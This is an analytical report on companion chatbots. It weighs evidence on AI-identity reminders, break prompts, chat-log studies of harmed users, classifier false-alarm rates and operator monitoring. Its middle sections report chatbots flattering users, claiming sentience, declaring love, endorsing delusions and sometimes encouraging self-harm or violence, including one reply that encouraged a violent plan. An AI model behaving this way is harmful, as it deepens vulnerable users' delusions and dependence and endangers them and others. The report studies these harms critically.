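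But several users in the Replika study mentioned forgetting that Replika wasn't human, and others asked seemingly sincere questions about whether it was sentient. The app encouraged the confusion by calling itself "alive" and, when someone asked if it was sentient, replying "I might be". The study can't show how common such confusion is, because the researchers chose posts by keyword and people who post on a Replika forum may not resemble other users.

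The idea that a reminder would make people confide more has less support. The Replika posters did value a listener that didn't judge them. Frei and Sparzynski (2025) similarly write in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions* that knowing a system is artificial can increase trust and self-disclosure, particularly among socially anxious people. However, if users already know they are talking to an AI, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide. It could affect them only by bringing that fact back to mind, which might weaken their attachment instead. The German students who believed their partner was an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close to it.

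As for distress, Campos-Castillo cites research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people take comfort from a chatbot and are also sad that it is artificial. Laestadius told Kokal that some Replika users had felt suicidal after the chatbot did something that broke the illusion. In the 2022 study, though, the upsetting events were hurtful or erratic replies, scripted therapy exercises, software updates, and the company's decision in late 2020 to charge for features that had been free. These users had lost a companion's affection or a familiar personality, which a reminder doesn't take away. Their reactions show how badly some people can take a disruption to the relationship, but not whether a reminder would feel like one.

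### The case for reminders

According to Kokal, an expert panel of the American Psychological Association encourages developers to notify users that they are talking to an AI. These notifications are most likely to help people who are no longer sure what they are talking to. Laestadius herself says that someone can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is a bit sentient. Belief in a conscious AI was also the most common theme among the delusions that Morrin and colleagues analysed. A message that plainly comes from the operator, not the character, might help someone who is starting to believe that an AI is conscious.

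The usual reminder wording is badly suited to this purpose, because someone who thinks an AI has become conscious can still agree that it is an AI and not a human. Campos-Castillo told Higley that New York's reminder must also state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the enacted text requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human.

Frei and Sparzynski prefer the approach of a North Carolina bill, SB624, which would require a companion chatbot to tell users that it is neither a person nor sentient, that it is a statistical model built to imitate conversation, and that it feels no love or lust. This at least contradicts the mistaken belief that the chatbot has feelings. A convinced user might still conclude that the company is forcing the AI to deny its feelings, especially if the chatbot declares its love in the next message.

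Reminders also cost the operator almost nothing and take the user only a few seconds, so even a small benefit to a few people would justify them if they harmed no one else. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo give a plausible reason to think reminders could hurt some people, but they don't estimate how many. Repetition may also reduce attention, since someone who has closed fifty identical notices may close the next one without reading it, even if it contains a helpline number.

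A reminder probably has little effect on most attached users, because it tells them something they already know. It could have a larger effect on the most isolated and the most confused users, and could either help or harm them.

### What a break prompt can do

A break prompt avoids much of this dispute because it doesn't have to mention AI. OpenAI introduced one in ChatGPT on 4 August 2025 and announced it in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). Users see a pop-up with a message that they have been chatting for a while and the question "is this a good time for a break?" Neither of its two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", mentions stopping.

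OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when and how the prompt appears, but it did not say how long a session has to last first. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* adds that the prompts go to all users. The company doesn't seem to have published any measure of whether they work, although it could easily compare how soon people leave with and without one. Some other operators send break prompts or time reminders because the law requires them to, as in California for known minors (until January 2027) and in China.

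Time away from a chatbot may well help, if people take it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Software on their computers blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, which also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

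Those are small effects, and the trial found no significant change in people's emotional state. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced how lonely they said they felt. They had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and 84.4% used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. Someone without such friends might experience the two weeks very differently.

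The trial also gives little reason to think that daily minutes identify the people who most need a break. Participants who spent more time on AI each day did not benefit more from giving it up, but those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did. In any case, Zhao and colleagues enforced the break, whereas users can ignore a pop-up that suggests one.

### Lessons from gambling and social media

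Gambling companies have used pop-ups and forced breaks for years, and researchers have tested them on real customers. This evidence applies to chatbots only by analogy, because a gambler places hundreds of quick bets and loses money on them, while a chatbot user may be looking for comfort and getting it.

In gambling generally, pop-up messages have had moderate short-term effects, though results vary widely between studies. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) analyses the most useful experiment for this question. Norway's national gambling operator already imposed a 90-second break on its online customers after an hour of continuous play. For about a month in 2020, it kept roughly 60% of them on that system and randomly assigned the rest to breaks of 90 seconds, five minutes or fifteen minutes, with a logout button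 on the pop-up. The data covered 23,234 gamblers.

Gamblers given longer forced breaks stayed away longer after the break ended, and they used the logout button more. Fifteen-minute breaks had a disproportionately large effect. But people didn't bet less once they returned. Most of the effect disappeared when the operator went back to 90-second breaks, and it persisted mainly among people who had received many long breaks. Adding a personal message about recent wins and losses made no difference. Everyone in the experiment had breaks, so the results don't show whether a 90-second break is better than none.

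An earlier Norwegian study, *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, had less encouraging results. It examined 7,190 players on lottery terminals who were forced to stop for 90 seconds after an hour. The break had no significant effect on how much they bet or how long they played in their next session, and they spent more than comparable players over the following 24 hours. However, the comparison players had chosen to stop just before the hour, so they may have been less keen to continue.

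Social media companies have relied on gentler tools. TikTok introduced a default prompt for teenagers after 60 minutes of use a day. In the company's tests, their average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, or about 1.4%, according to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024). TikTok judged the tool by whether it improved public trust in the company, according to internal documents that OPB describes.

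*Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) describes further internal documents from lawsuits against TikTok and Meta. TikTok's leadership at first required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use a break feature they had to switch on themselves. Many of the companies' safety tools, including screen-time settings and break reminders, were used by fewer than 2% of minors. Plaintiffs have a strong incentive to select the most damaging passages, but the usage figures are the companies' own.

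ChatGPT's break prompt doesn't depend on users switching it on, so it avoids the problem Meta foresaw. It is more like TikTok's default prompt, after which most teenagers evidently kept using the app. If chatbot users respond the same way, an effective prompt will have to stop the conversation for a while, as the Norwegian operator stopped play. Unlike a fifteen-minute break from a slot machine, a fifteen-minute break from a chatbot could be dangerous for someone in the middle of a crisis. An enforced break would need an exception for such conversations or a direct route to human help.

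### Eighty-five hours without a reminder

Suppose a teenager talks to a companion chatbot for 2 hours and 50 minutes every night for 30 nights, a total of 85 hours. If each night counts as a new session, she never reaches a three-hour trigger. In New York, she would see a notice only when she started each night.

The table shows how other triggers would treat her. The last two are not in any of the laws discussed here.

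| Trigger | What she would see in 30 nights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours in one session | No reminders | Misses anyone who stops just short |
| Two hours in one session, as in China | 30 reminders, one a night | Misses people who have many short sessions |
| Every 30 minutes, as in the proposed GUARD Act | 150 reminders, five a night | So frequent that she may stop reading them |
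| Every three hours of total use | 28 reminders, the first of them ten minutes into the second night | Arrives at arbitrary points in a conversation |
| Ten hours in a week | First reminder on the fourth night | Treats homework and a crisis alike |
| Emotional or intimate content | Depends on what she writes | Software may misread the conversation |

California's limits for children, due in July 2027, would do more than any of these reminders. They would cap her time on one operator's companion chatbots at two hours a day, or 60 hours a month, unless a parent lifted the limit. She could still move to another operator's app for the remaining 50 minutes.

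The example shows a gap in the three-hour rules, but closing it would help her only if reminders work. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo might say she is better off without the other 28 or 150 reminders.

### Interval, total use or content?

A session timer is the simplest trigger for a reminder or break prompt and needs only information from the current conversation, but some evidence suggests that it measures the wrong thing. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who felt dependent typically used one several times a day, compared with several times a week for the rest, and their use had grown more. Neither the length of a single session nor the time since they first used a chatbot distinguished the two groups.

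Milton and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the three-hour rules, but they caution that their findings are not enough to justify changing policy immediately. Many of the participants who felt dependent on a chatbot meant that they relied on it for schoolwork, programming or everyday decisions, and only five used one for companionship. The survey also can't establish whether frequent use leads to dependence or the reverse.

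Counting total use over a week would catch both the teenager in the example and someone who opens an app forty times a day for five minutes. It might also catch a lasting habit early. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who used Character.AI more intensively at the start of the study were more likely to still be using it at the follow-up. They also later used chatbots more for companionship and disclosed more about themselves. This trigger would be easy to build because an operator already knows how much time is spent on each account, but it would miss people who split their use between several accounts or apps.

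Both kinds of timer run regardless of what the user is writing about. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. This is meant to remind users who are forming an attachment without interrupting everyone else.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would expect the most harm in those conversations. They think a reminder is riskier when someone has turned to the chatbot out of loneliness, and may be less harmful when the exchange is less intense. Both positions make sense if "emotional" covers two different situations. A user who writes that her companion has become conscious may need to hear that it hasn't, while one who writes that nobody would miss her needs a person to talk to and can be reminded later what a chatbot is. A content trigger could handle these situations differently if the software can tell them apart.

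Operators can compare wordings cheaply before showing them to vulnerable users. BIT (2025), a British organisation that tests policies experimentally, randomly showed 4,532 adults one of three safer-gambling messages or none on a simulated gambling site, then asked about their intentions to protect themselves. A similar test could establish which chatbot reminders people understand and which they find upsetting, but the answers of people imagining a relationship with a chatbot are a poor guide to how people in one would react.

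### A trial that could settle the question

The participants would have to be people who already use a companion chatbot heavily, and the study would have to run on the app they normally use. At least at first, the participants should be adults living somewhere that doesn't already require repeated reminders for adults, such as California. New York does require them, so a study there couldn't legally have a control group that goes without.

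The operator would randomly assign them to one of four conditions for six months:

- an AI-identity disclosure at the start and nothing further;
- the same disclosure, plus a reminder after every five hours of total use;
- the same disclosure, plus a break prompt on that schedule that doesn't mention AI;
- the same disclosure, plus an enforced fifteen-minute break on that schedule, with human help available throughout.

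Comparing the reminder with the break prompt would separate the effect of being told that the chatbot is an AI from the effect of being interrupted. To test whether timing matters, the software could also randomise whether a reminder due during an emotional conversation appears at once or waits until the subject changes. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, distress should rise after the immediate reminders, especially among people with few human contacts.

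The researchers would need to measure loneliness, dependence, contact with other people, belief that the chatbot is conscious, and time spent on all chatbots, since people may switch apps. They should follow participants for several months after the messages stop, because the gambling effects faded quickly. An independent board should be able to halt any study condition that seems to be hurting people.

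A trial would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the effect on loneliness in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. Detecting rare harms would take far more people. If one user in a thousand had a suicidal crisis during the trial and reminders doubled that rate, researchers would need about 23,500 people per group to have the same chance of detecting the increase.

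Only the large operators have that many heavy users. Laestadius told Kokal that researchers can't easily reproduce an emotional crisis in a laboratory, that ethical approval for such work is hard to get, and that the companies hold the data. She wants the companies to share it with researchers and to commit in advance to disclosing the findings, whatever they are.

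## What can chat logs show about harm?

Without a trial like that, the most detailed evidence about heavy users comes from their saved conversations. Unlike a survey, a log preserves exactly what a chatbot wrote to someone in a crisis. Logs are much weaker evidence of how many people reach a crisis, or why.

In March 2026, Moore and colleagues published what appears to be the first in-depth study of logs from people who say that a chatbot harmed them. Many of the 19 participants came from a support group, and others had appeared in news stories about delusions. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. One participant accounts for 31% of all the messages.

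One participant came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. A participant who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

### How the researchers labelled the messages

There were too many messages to read closely, so the researchers wrote 28 labels, called codes, and had an LLM judge apply them. The codes cover sycophancy, romantic and friendly attachment, delusions, suicide and violence, and what users wrote about isolation or a diagnosis. Each code has a definition with exclusions. The code for suicidal thoughts, for example, requires an explicit wish or plan to die or self-harm, now or in the future.

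The judge received each message with the three before it, and had to explain its decision and quote the relevant words. It scored messages the same way as the judge in DelusionEval, with a cut-off of 7 out of 10 for some codes and 9 for others.

To check the judge, the researchers took ten messages it had flagged and ten random ones for each code, 560 in all. Three researchers labelled each message without seeing the judge's answer. The judge's labels matched the human majority's 77.9% of the time.

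### What a kappa of 0.566 means

A figure like 77.9% is hard to interpret alone, because two raters who guessed would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. In the test, the human majority applied the code to 34.1% of the messages and the judge applied it to 53.4%. If both had labeled messages at random at those rates, they would both have said yes 18.2% of the time and both said no 30.7% of the time, for a chance agreement of about 49%. They actually agreed on 77.9% of the messages, so kappa is (0.779 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or roughly 0.57, a little over half of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The published value is 0.566.

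Kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, matters most for rare events. Two clinicians rated each of the 185 accounts of harm that Morrin and colleagues analysed, and they agreed 93.5% of the time on whether an account described harm to others. Kappa was only 0.27 because few accounts mentioned such harm, and raters who nearly always answered "no" would have agreed about 91% of the time by chance. The clinicians agreed less often on whether an account described delusions (70.8%), but kappa was higher (0.52).

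The three human raters in the chat log study agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.613, using a version of the statistic for more than two raters. The judge was therefore not much worse than a person at a task on which people often disagree. It wrongly applied a code 116 times and missed one only eight times. The second figure understates how often it misses codes, because half of the test messages were ones it had already flagged. Among the random messages, it missed six of the 25 that humans coded.

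### Sentience, flattery and romance

The table shows some of the main results and the reliability of each code. Each share is an average of the participants' individual rates, so the most prolific participant does not dominate it.

| Code | Average share of messages | Judge's flags that humans confirmed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 | 0.50 |
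| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 | 0.25 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 | 0.49 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 | 0.89 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 | 0.90 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 | 0.40 |

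Each check used only 20 messages, so the kappas are rough estimates. Even so, the finding about sentience is among the most solid. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and did so in all but one of the logs. However, the code for sentience is broad and includes any message in which the chatbot attributes an emotion to itself, such as "I love you", as well as outright claims to be conscious.

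The figure for grand significance is much less reliable, because humans rejected nine of the judge's 13 flags. In one case the researchers reviewed, the judge had flagged effusive praise of a user's painting.

Moore and colleagues also report that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic and that more than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion. Both totals combine several codes, some quite mild. "You're on the right track" counts as sycophancy, and so does an accurate summary of what the user just wrote, which therapists do on purpose. The delusion total includes messages with mystical themes such as souls or astrology. A chatbot might be just as encouraging to someone writing a cookery blog, but the study didn't include such users for comparison.

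One passage of the paper reports that all 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and another gives 15. Both could be right, because the table of results shows that 15 participants had at least five such messages. Fifteen is the safer figure, since a single flagged message might easily be a mistake. In the test, humans rejected a quarter of the judge's flags for this code.

### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

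Two of the researchers read every user message that the judge had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, because errors matter most in these categories. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal flags (85%) and 82 of the 133 violent ones (62%). They didn't search the unflagged messages in the same way, so it is unclear how many the judge missed. For example, it might have missed someone who used a euphemism for suicide.

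They then examined the three messages that followed each confirmed one.

| What the chatbot did within three messages | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings behind them | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged the act or helped with it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

For suicidal thoughts, the second row includes referrals to outside help. One sentence in the paper gives the rate at which chatbots encouraged violence as 17%, not 33.3%. This is almost certainly an error, because 16.7% is the rate at which they discouraged violence, and the researchers' later summary also gives 33.3% for encouragement.

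A bigger problem is that the researchers checked the users' messages one by one but relied on the judge to classify the chatbots' replies. In the 560-message test, humans confirmed only three of the judge's ten flags in each of three categories: encouraging violence, encouraging self-harm and discouraging violence. The judge counted one reply as discouraging violence towards others when it was a plea to put down a knife, apparently addressed to someone at risk of hurting themselves. Flags that come straight after a violent message are probably more accurate than others, but the true rate of encouragement could still be well below a third.

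The percentages also come from very few people. Only three participants had five or more messages expressing suicidal thoughts, and only two had that many expressing violent thoughts.

One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and, if he still wanted to burn them afterwards, do it with her beside him. That reply was a serious failure, however rare such replies are.

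### Do declarations of love prolong a conversation?

The study's best-known statistical result is that conversations last more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot wrote it. Messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient also predicted longer conversations. To estimate this, the researchers fitted a separate regression for each code:

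log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

Raising e to the power β₁ gives the number of messages remaining after a message with the code, divided by the number remaining after a message without it at the same relative position in a conversation.

The regression can't show that romance keeps people talking. Ten messages remain halfway through a 20-message conversation, and 500 remain halfway through a 1,000-message one. Of two messages at the same relative position, the one with more messages after it must belong to the longer conversation. The result therefore shows little more than that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations.

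Declarations of love could be linked to longer conversations for several reasons. A declaration might hold the user's attention, or a long conversation might give romance time to develop. People who treat a chatbot as a partner may also write at length about everything. The margins of error account for similarities among messages from the same person, but the estimate itself still includes differences between people. A better test would take conversations by the same user that had all reached, say, 50 messages, and compare how many went on to 100 with and without a declaration of love.

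The study also found that chatbots were 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience, within three messages after a user expressed romantic interest. This is better evidence that chatbots return users' affection, because it shows the order of events. But the comparison is with the chatbots' average behaviour across all conversations, including practical ones. A user and a chatbot already in a romantic scene will both keep producing romantic lines, so some of the increase may reflect the scene rather than the chatbot returning the user's affection.

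### Why most alarms would be false

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. The judge's precision for suicidal thoughts was 85% in the logs of people who had come to harm. It would probably be lower among ordinary users, who are far less likely to be suicidal but just as likely to write song lyrics, crime fiction and dark jokes.

Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 1,500 of them are at risk of suicide. A classifier flags 90% of the people at risk and 1% of everyone else.

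- It finds 90% of 1,500 people at risk, which is 1,350.
- It wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 people, which is 9,985.
- Its precision is 1,350 divided by 11,335, or 12%.

The classifier is rarely wrong about any one person, but about seven out of eight of its alarms are false because it checks far more people who should not be flagged than people who should.

The same classifier can look excellent in a test where real cases are more common than in actual use. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers for emotional overreliance on sets of messages where one in five was a real case. They warn that the precision they measured would not hold at the much lower rates found in actual conversations. The table shows results for a million users under different assumptions, with the classifier always catching 90% of those at risk.

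| Share of users at risk | Share of the others wrongly flagged | Real cases found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (as in the test sets) | 1% | 180,000 | 8,000 | 96% |
| 0.15% | 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.15% | 0.1% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 0.07% | 1% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |

The chat log study offers a rough check on whether a 1% error rate is realistic. It had 12 false flags for suicidal thoughts among roughly 180,000 user messages, or one in 15,000. At that rate, someone who sends 150 messages a week has about a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm that week. For violent thoughts, with 51 false flags, the chance would be around 4%. These estimates are rough because the 19 participants were not typical writers.

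False alarms also make it hard to measure how common a problem is. In the first example, the classifier flags 1.13% of users, over seven times the true share of 0.15%. A company can correct for this if it knows the classifier's error rates, but a small error in those rates can greatly distort the estimate. If the company thought the classifier wrongly flagged 1.1% of healthy users when the real figure was 1%, it would estimate that only 0.04% of users were at risk.

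### How common is the harm?

Several organisations have nevertheless tried to count cases. OpenAI and Anthropic used their own chat traffic. Nguyen and colleagues studied conversations donated by companion-app users who had answered a survey about attachment, so the users were not selected for having come to harm. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of psychiatric records in central Denmark. The table also includes the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed.

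| Source | Sample | Who judged the cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users active in a week, October 2025 | Company analysis using its own definitions | Signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in 0.15%, psychosis or mania in 0.07%, heightened attachment in 0.15% |
| Anthropic | 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, checked against human labels | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300 |
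| Nguyen and colleagues | 114 transcripts from 110 adults using Character.AI or Replika | Three to five people per transcript | Signs of overreliance in 63.2%, visible harm in 10.5% |
| Aarhus University | 53,974 psychiatric patients, September 2022 to June 2025 | Two researchers reading notes that mentioned chatbots | Possible harm to 38 patients |
| Morrin and colleagues | 185 accounts of harm, August 2025 to February 2026 | Two clinicians per account | Delusions in 102, which the chatbot had validated in 50 |

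The results differ so much mainly because they measure different things.

OpenAI's percentages describe users who seem to be in trouble, whether or not ChatGPT had anything to do with it. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, points out that the company's chief executive had recently put its weekly users at 800 million. At that size, 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000. But among 800 million people, many would be suicidal or psychotic in any given week even without a chatbot. The figures show how many people in distress OpenAI has some responsibility to answer well, but not how many it has harmed.

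OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improve, and it acknowledged the problem of false alarms in a footnote. It did not give the error rates behind the estimates, so outsiders can't make the correction described above.

Anthropic counted conversations instead of people, and it measured potential for harm, so a conversation could count as severe if Claude confirmed without caveats that a user had a rare disease, even if the user then went to a doctor and learned otherwise. Milder cases were far more common, at roughly one conversation in 60. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't tell whether the rise came from changes in Claude, in its users or in the kind of conversation people chose to rate.

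Those ratings also show why user satisfaction is a poor measure of safety. People rated conversations that could harm them more favourably than usual. When they appeared to have acted on Claude's advice, for example by sending a partner a message it had drafted, their ratings fell below average. But people who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated those conversations favourably. In an earlier analysis of emotional conversations, Anthropic found that users' messages became more positive as the conversations went on. That could be because Claude had comforted them or because it had agreed with them.

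The 63.2% from Character.AI and Replika includes people who confided about their private lives or treated the chatbot as a real companion, and Nguyen and colleagues stress that such behaviour doesn't amount to harm. Five transcripts contained 61% of all the messages that showed overreliance, so most of the others had only a few. The harms in the 12 transcripts that make up the 10.5% were mainly dependency and negative emotions such as anger and distress, though one transcript mentioned a divorce. A harm counted only if the conversation linked it to the AI itself. This test is stricter than OpenAI's, but it can miss harms that users never mention to the chatbot, such as damage to a marriage.

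The Danish figure is almost certainly too low. Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, and the researchers searched only for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. Among the 126 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot, they found possible harm in 38, including 11 with delusions and six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another 32 seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as for company or to learn about their condition. Aarhus University reports a clear increase in notes describing possible harm. More patients may be coming to harm, but more were also using chatbots, and staff may have become more likely to record such cases.

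The 185 accounts show how much the source of an account matters, though they can't provide a rate. The share mentioning isolation differed by 54 percentage points between people's accounts of themselves and accounts from relatives or friends. A person with a delusion may not notice it, but relatives may also be more likely to write in about severe cases.

### What is missing from a log

The study of 19 users has no comparison group, which is its most serious gap. To learn which chatbot behaviours are warning signs, researchers would need to apply the same 28 codes to the chats of people who used GPT-4o just as heavily without coming to harm. If chatbots praised those people in 65% of messages too, praise alone would be useless as a warning sign. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this and don't propose their codes as a way to tell delusional conversations from ordinary ones.

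In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built a comparison group by simulating users. They matched Reddit users who wrote often in forums about paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality with users who posted about subjects such as cooking or engineering. They gave a language model five posts by each person and had it imitate that person in a 34-turn conversation with a chatbot. A classifier scored how closely each message resembled posts from the first group's forums. The scores rose steadily for the first group but stayed level or fell for the second.

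This suggests that a chatbot can build on worries that someone already has, at least in a simulation. But the second group didn't have those worries, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened to the first group without a chatbot. The model imitating the users might have developed the worries further whoever it was talking to. In a later, more informative step, the researchers gave the chatbot the simulated user's current score so that it could adapt its replies, and the scores rose much less. Only the chatbot's instructions had changed, so they must account for the difference. It is still unknown whether real people would respond the same way.

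Chat logs contain diagnoses or outcomes only by chance. The study of 19 users had no medical records, and most participants did not give their age. When a log stops, the user may have recovered, lost interest, moved to another app or gone into hospital. The record of the conversation can also be incomplete. ChatGPT's export files keep alternative versions of a conversation when a user edits a message or asks for a new reply, and the researchers had to choose one. They also left out messages that were hidden from users but may have influenced the chatbot's replies.

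Chat logs also leave out anything about a person's life that they didn't type in. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a psychiatric case report, describes a patient whose psychosis was drug-induced. Clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors rather than the main cause, but someone who read only the chat might see a clear case of a machine feeding a delusion. Interviews can fill in some of this background. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) asked nine people who had been through such spirals how their thoughts, feelings and behaviour had changed. The participants' answers depend on memory, and on their having come to see the experience as a spiral.

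Finally, a log can't always show whether someone meant what they wrote. "I love you" may be sincere or a line in a story, and the code for romantic interest counts both. Moore and colleagues revised their judge many times to better separate role-play from belief, but still list this as a weakness. Nguyen and colleagues read their 155 transcripts and removed 41 that were purely role-play. But fiction can turn into belief, so excluding it can remove the beginning of a case. One of the 19 participants started by writing a screenplay with the chatbot and became strongly attached to a recurring character.

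### From sequence to cause

Loneliness can lead to chatbot use as well as result from it, and the same uncertainty applies to delusions. If a log ends with a user who believes he is a prophet, a reader can't tell from the log alone whether the chatbot led him to that belief or a developing psychotic illness made him write more.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, also concludes that reports of "AI psychosis", in which symptoms appear or worsen during chatbot use, can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion but can't establish that it did. Other kinds of research haven't yet established this either. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found 119 relevant articles, including theoretical papers, tests of chatbots on invented cases, and studies that linked problematic use with poor mental health without showing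 which came first.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist behind the Danish study, thinks clinicians shouldn't wait for proof. He told Aarhus University that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That seems reasonable as advice, because asking a patient about chatbot use takes little effort and the possible harm is serious. The same evidence would be a weaker basis for claiming that a particular chatbot caused a particular case of illness, which many of the lawsuits have to show.

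Sudden changes to a chatbot could provide better evidence of cause. Of the 185 accounts, 86 gave a date for the start of the harm, and these dates cluster between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory of earlier conversations and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. These changes may have done damage, but Morrin and colleagues point out that growing use of chatbots could also explain the timing. The dates may also reflect what people remembered best, because the support group only began collecting accounts in August, when recent events would have been freshest in their minds.

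An operator could test this properly by applying the same classifier to conversations from the weeks just before and after such an update. Divorce or drug use might explain one user's delusions, but rates of either are unlikely to jump across millions of users on the day a company changes its model. If signs of delusion in users' own messages rose abruptly at that point, the chatbot would be the most likely cause. Even a classifier with many false alarms could detect the jump, as long as the update did not change its false alarm rate.

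## How are conversations monitored, and what follows an alert?

An operator that monitors conversations has to decide how much of a user's history the software reads, how it scores risk, what score triggers an alert and what happens next.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's procedure, mainly for threats of violence. Software, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, scans what users write and do. When it flags an account or conversation, a trained reviewer reads the surrounding messages and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, send it for closer investigation or find that the user broke the rules, which can lead to a ban. In a few cases, OpenAI contacts a parent or the police.

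Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that, when some users were becoming delusional, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. The Raines say that software was already scoring their son's messages for self-harm. Both accounts can be true if nobody was using the scores to find people in danger.

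Anthropic said in December 2025 that a classifier scans conversations on Claude.ai and displays a banner with sources of human help when it detects possible suicidal thoughts. Moore and colleagues mention that Character.AI announced it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. Ending those chats removes the need to detect danger in them, provided the company can tell who is under 18.

### Why one message is rarely enough

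The simplest system scores each message separately. It can catch someone who states a plan to die, but it does badly when danger builds slowly. Suppose a man mentions on Monday that he has found a new home for his dog, on Wednesday that he has repaid a friend, and on Friday that he wants help with letters to his family. Each message is ordinary on its own, but together they could mean that he is preparing to die or that he is moving abroad.

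A system that assesses each message separately can miss a risk that shows only across many messages. Suppose one user in 1,000 is at risk, and a user sends ten messages, each of which someone at risk is twice as likely to send as anyone else. Assessed separately, each message raises the probability that the user is at risk from 0.1% to only 0.2%, far too little to justify an alert. If the messages were independent pieces of evidence, together they would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the probability to about 51%. Real messages aren't independent, since someone writing a sad novel could easily send all ten, so the true figure would be lower.

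Emotional dependence is similarly hard to see in a single message. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of overreliance in most of the companion-app transcripts they studied, but in only 9.8% of the users' turns. They argue that operators should respond to recurring and compounding patterns instead of isolated signals, and match the response to the pattern.

They also found that open-source models could satisfactorily detect 12 of 14 kinds of overreliance in at least one of the set-ups they tried, which suggests that a small company could afford such monitoring. The result is somewhat optimistic, though, because an operator has to choose a set-up before knowing which one will work, and some of the behaviours came from only a few users.

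*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that preferences shifted gradually in the OpenAI and MIT trial. After four weeks, participants assigned to discuss personal matters had a 10.3% lower preference for discussing them with a human and an 11.6% higher preference for discussing them with an AI. Preferences hardly changed among participants assigned impersonal topics. These stated preferences may not match what people do. Still, a month of such conversations could easily include no message that any classifier would flag.

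Shi and colleagues want chatbots to notify users when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support. They would also limit what a chatbot remembers between emotional conversations, because memory speeds up attachment. This limit would make danger that builds slowly harder to detect unless the operator kept a separate safety record.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

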